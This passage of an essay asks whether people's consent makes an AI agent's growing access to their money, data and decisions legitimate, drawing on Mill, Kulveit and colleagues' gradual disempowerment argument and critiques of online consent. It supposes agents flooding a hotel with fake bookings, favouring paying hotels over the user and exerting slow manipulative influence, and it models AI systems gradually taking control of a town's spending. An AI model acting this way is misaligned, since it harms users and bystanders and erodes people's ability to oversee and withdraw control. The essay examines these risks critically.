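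However, the AI system probably gained nothing independently. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that Ayrey controls Truth Terminal, modifies its code and could end it at any moment, and that Andreessen knew he was really giving the money to Ayrey. The journalist Burt Helm likewise describes the gift as an apparent attempt to fund Ayrey's project. A separate list of grants, a16z's *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, also names Ayrey, with the bot's account in brackets. The case is therefore good evidence that someone can make an informed gift to a project presented as an autonomous AI, but poor evidence about gifts to a system that nobody can switch off.

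The gift also had effects beyond the money itself. An anonymous developer later created GOAT, a token associated with the bot, and by October 2024 the token's market value was $300 million, six thousand times what Andreessen gave. He could consent to losing his own money, but not to any effects the token had on other people's money.

### Is valid consent enough?

Suppose Helen knowingly gives a company lifelong access to her mailbox in return for one free night in a hotel. Most philosophers who write about exploitation would say that the company wrongs her because the exchange is unfair. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues instead that her valid consent makes the deal *pro tanto* permissible, meaning that its unfairness to her doesn't make it wrong, though something else may.

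Even with valid consent, an AI's gain in access can be illegitimate because it harms outsiders. If Helen lets an agent use her laptop's computing power, and it floods a hotel's website with fake bookings, her consent covers the use of her laptop but not the harm to the hotel. Likewise, an account holder's consent doesn't cover other people whose letters and voices reach an agent through that account. Requiring consent from everyone the agent affects would go too far. When the agent finds Helen a cheaper room, it affects the hotel that loses her booking, but that hotel should not have a veto. Judging legitimacy therefore requires an account of which harms count, and consent can't provide one.

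Another problem is that people can consent to give up the power to change their minds. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave. He reasoned that we leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and this man would be using his liberty to give up all of it. Mill wrote that freedom does not require that a person be "free not to be free". Robert Nozick disagreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), holding that a free system would allow the sale.

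Helen could sign over her savings, passwords and account-recovery codes to a travel assistant on terms that only the assistant can change. Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery applies to the clause about changing the terms rather than the amount of money. A kidney donor's consent can be valid even though she can never get the kidney back, and she still makes her own decisions after the operation. Helen, however, would be giving up decisions she has not yet faced. A court that followed Mill could treat her present permission as valid but refuse to enforce the clause that stops her withdrawing it.

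A grant can also become hard to reverse without any such clause. Pistilli and Trevelin call one form of this the *temporality problem*. A person consents to the use of her data at one moment, but once a company has trained a model on it, she can't withdraw it as simply as she gave it. Removing its influence may mean training the model again, and "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove particular data, are still difficult to use on large models. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an *autonomy trap*, in which consenting reduces a person's later choices. For example, people who share their financial histories help lenders build systems that may later refuse them credit. They write about training data, but an agent can create the same trap. If Helen's assistant manages her money for ten years, she keeps the legal right to dismiss it but may no longer know which bills she has or how to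 pay them.

Ordinary professional help has this effect too. People forget how to do their own taxes once they hire an accountant, but nobody thinks the accountant has enslaved them, because they can hire another one who can read the old one's files. Helen would keep a similar freedom if the company had to transfer her records and standing instructions to any replacement she chose.

### When every grant is valid

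The objections so far concern particular grants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that comes from a very large number of grants that may each be harmless. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because firms and states need human work. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and they can spend mainly because they earn wages. If AI systems replace most human labour, less money will go to workers, and businesses will have less reason to provide what workers want. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages will also have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue.

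People can lose influence to AI systems even if no AI system seeks power. A company that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and people who avoid AI systems find it harder to take part in a culture that relies on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might even grow richer for a time, which would hide their loss of influence.

This is a serious difficulty for the consent proposal, because every household and company could validly agree to its own part. An invented example makes the arithmetic clear. A town has 1,000 households, and each spends 3,000 dollars a month. Every year, each household lets its agent decide how to spend a tenth of whatever the household still decides for itself. After *n* years, people decide 0.9ⁿ of the town's spending, and agents decide the rest:

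| Year | New monthly spending each household hands over | Share of the town's spending that agents decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | 10% |
| 4 | $219 | 34% |
| 7 | $159 | 52% |
| 14 | $76 | 77% |
| 20 | $41 | 88% |

Agents come to control more than half of the town's spending in the seventh year, through grants about half the size of those in the first year. No household ever decides whether agents should control most of the spending, and a household that objected could do little about it. If one family refused from the start, the agents' share in year seven would fall from 52.2 to 52.1 percent.

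The example also shows how control can concentrate in one company. Suppose 600 of the households use the same company's agent. By year seven, each has let that agent decide how to spend about 1,565 dollars a month, an arrangement the household may find convenient. The company's software then directs about 939,000 dollars a month, nearly a third of the town's spending. The software could put a shop out of business by ranking it lower, a power that no single household had to give.

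A household can let an agent choose its groceries without losing control. In year seven, any household could still take back its grants, and if the agents buy what people want, the town may be better off. Households lose control when the grants change everyone's alternatives. If most orders come from agents, shops may stop printing prices or answering the telephone, and a family that wants to shop for itself will find it slow and expensive. Its neighbours' valid grants have then left it with worse options, but its own next grant could still be valid under most tests of coercion, because nobody has threatened it and it has no right to a shop with a telephone.

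Critics are most likely to dispute the smooth curve in the table. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios treat society as sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that makes the trend worse but none that slows it down. He cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. People respond to what they think is happening, so a rumour that the town's main agent had leaked card numbers could undo seven years of grants in a weekend.

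Jedlička is right that nobody can predict the town's future from a formula. He is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss whether governments, markets and culture could correct one another, and conclude that the same pressures would weaken all three. But even if the residents resist, that doesn't answer the objection to the consent proposal. If they stop the trend, they will probably do it together, through a boycott or a vote, because they object to the total access they have granted, even though no individual grant made it wrong. They will also find it much easier while people can still disconnect their agents without much trouble.

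### Relying on imperfect consent

Valid consent therefore isn't sufficient to make an AI's gain in access legitimate. Whether it is necessary depends partly on how demanding the standard of validity is. Faden and Beauchamp's standard, autonomous authorization, requires substantial understanding. Miller and Wertheimer reject that requirement in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011). They think someone's consent is valid when the other party treats that person fairly as they make a decision that fits their own preferences and values.

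Miller and Wertheimer start from the *therapeutic misconception*, in which participants in medical research believe that the researchers are choosing treatments to benefit them individually. PRIM&R's *From the Director Informed Consent Fair Transaction and Fond Remembrance*, a research ethics group's tribute to Wertheimer, describes two of their cases. In one, a trial randomly assigns patients to one of two standard treatments for depression with similar risks and benefits. The researchers explain this clearly, but some patients still think a doctor will pick the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer would accept these patients' consent, because turning them away would be disrespectful and do them no good. In the other case, some patients will get a placebo. The same misunderstanding invalidates consent here, because patients could go untreated without realizing it.

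The model is also meant to be fair to researchers, who can't see into participants' minds and need to know when they may proceed. Testing everyone's comprehension in a low-risk study would cost a great deal and protect hardly anyone.

Much of this applies to AI agents. Suppose Helen thinks her assistant considers each hotel the way a human travel agent would, but it ranks them by a formula. If the formula serves her interests and the company has explained it, the company may fairly rely on her permission to book a 90-dollar room. If the formula favours hotels that pay the company, her mistake is more like the placebo patient's. Her imperfect consent to the booking also wouldn't justify the company in managing her savings, where a misunderstanding could cost her far more.

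A good objection in PRIM&R's post is that people should know they are taking part in research, however small the risk, because research aims at general knowledge rather than at what is best for them. Similarly, Helen should always know whether her assistant is working for her or for someone else, even when only a few dollars are at stake. Miller and Wertheimer also rely on regular ethics review, which Helen's assistant lacks.

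A requester who knows the grantor's weaknesses must do more to make a request fair. A researcher who meets a patient for an hour may not notice that she agrees to things when she is tired. Helen's assistant has years of evidence that she says yes late at night and can't refuse anything that might help her sister, so the company can't rely on a rule meant for people who had no way of knowing. It should have the assistant save large requests for the morning, mention her sister in them only when they really concern her sister, and check Helen's understanding of any point it expects her to misunderstand.

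Using such knowledge isn't always unfair. Jenkins and colleagues compare an agent that nudges someone to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk with one that gives the same nudge mainly to satisfy her insurer. She may not be able to tell the two apart, so a fair requester would say whose purpose the nudge serves and accept limits on how it uses what it knows about her. Jenkins and colleagues also warn that an agent closely tuned to one person can amplify her biases, and that slight, persistent influence may be more dangerous than an open attack. A company that reviewed requests only one at a time would miss such gradual influence, so it should also check how its assistant's requests to each user have changed over months.

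### The case against relying on consent online

Many legal scholars think that consent is already relied on far too heavily online. Richards and Hartzog (2019) argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* that consent works best when people make a choice infrequently, can easily imagine the possible harm, and have good reason to take the decision seriously. Online consent usually falls well short of these conditions. Richards and Hartzog sort its defects into unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent, and show how companies can manipulate people into acting against their own interests.

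Their three conditions help distinguish better grants from worse ones. Helen sets a 500-dollar card limit perhaps once a year, and she can easily picture losing 500 dollars. She also connects her mailbox only once, but most of the possible harms are harder to imagine. Her forty permission prompts during one trip fail the first condition badly, so it is unsurprising that she approves them reflexively.

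The law professor Daniel Solove goes further, arguing that most consent in privacy law is fictional. He proposes to call it *murky consent*, somewhere between full consent and none. He thinks lawmakers should treat it as a weak and restricted licence to use data, which a court might find invalid at any time. Companies that rely on it would have four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them, and to avoid unreasonable risks. Because this agreement is a legal fiction, he argues, the law should ensure that what people "agreed" to is good for them.

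*Consent as a Free Pass* (2019) makes the harsher criticism that asking for consent can itself harm people. It burdens them with decisions they can't meaningfully make, puts platforms' economic interests ahead of their rights, and makes alternatives seem unnecessary, since everyone has apparently agreed. Corren calls the first of these harms the *consent burden* and suggests that regulators weigh it as they do the cost of regulation to companies. For agents, this burden is easy to estimate. If a million subscribers each answered forty prompts, at about eight seconds each, they would spend nearly 89,000 hours on them. Corren thinks a heavy burden is a sign that companies are too powerful and that regulators have done too little.

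The problem may extend beyond technology. Levinson and Pozen, in *Disconsents*, describe a crisis of consent throughout American law, which has come to rely more on consent while doubts about its moral force have grown.

These criticisms are convincing about the forty-page notice and the stream of prompts, but less so when applied to every grant to an agent. People usually accept a privacy notice to get something else, and they can't change its wording. When Helen gives her assistant a card, she wants the grant itself and chooses the limit, so it would be odd to call her consent a fiction. If she didn't read the explanation for her mailbox grant, Solove's murky consent seems a better description of it. Calling it murky has a practical advantage over declaring the grant void, because the company could keep finding her train times but would have no claim to anything she wouldn't have expected.

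### Limits, duties and votes

The alternatives to consent restrict people's choices to very different degrees. Duties on providers restrict them least. If the law requires Helen's company to be loyal to her, she can still connect whatever she likes, but the company can't use the connection against her. Richards and Hartzog's alternative, a legal framework for protecting consumers' trust, works similarly. Such duties would have to apply even when a user clicks to waive them, or companies would add the waiver to the sign-up screen.

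Other rules would make some kinds of control *inalienable*, meaning that a person can't give them away even if she wants to. Helen might always keep the power to see what her assistant is doing, to stop it and to replace it. Such a rule would override some sensible choices. A gambler might want an agent that refuses him money for a month, however much he begs. But he needs that restriction only for the month, and someone other than the agent could have the power to lift it in an emergency. A rule against giving up control permanently would still allow that arrangement.

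Kulveit and colleagues also propose collective measures. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI-generated revenue, and restrict AI systems from owning assets or taking part in markets. A ban on ownership would probably not have prevented Andreessen's gift, because he could have paid Ayrey instead. A limit on how much spending any one company's agents may direct would matter much more to the invented town, though some households would resent it.

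*Should Patients Be Allowed to Pay Out of Pocket?* discusses a similar complaint about expensive cancer drugs that the Dutch health system doesn't fund. On Mill's principle, the state may restrict people against their will only "to prevent harm to others", so anyone who wants to stop patients from spending their own money on treatment has to show that it harms someone else. Helen could make the same argument about granting access to her own mailbox and savings, and for most grants she would be right.

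Accumulation is the exception, because it does harm others, as car exhaust does. One household's contribution is too small to notice, and no household can fix the problem by abstaining, but together they change the conditions in which everyone lives. This can justify a limit on the total even if no household chose badly. A vote for such a limit would not be consent either, since it would bind those who voted against it. The limit's authority has to come from a fair procedure, open to the people who would otherwise lose control.

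Kulveit and colleagues are not very optimistic about such limits, which they call stopgaps. The more valuable the thing a rule forbids, the harder companies will try to get around it, and a country that restricts its agents may lose ground to one that doesn't. Giving governments the job is also risky, because a state that protects people from AI companies gains power over those people at a time when it may need their work and taxes less. It therefore makes sense to start with measurement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision, which no household in the town could find out alone. If the council published that figure every month, residents could debate a limit in the third year, while most of them still did their own shopping.
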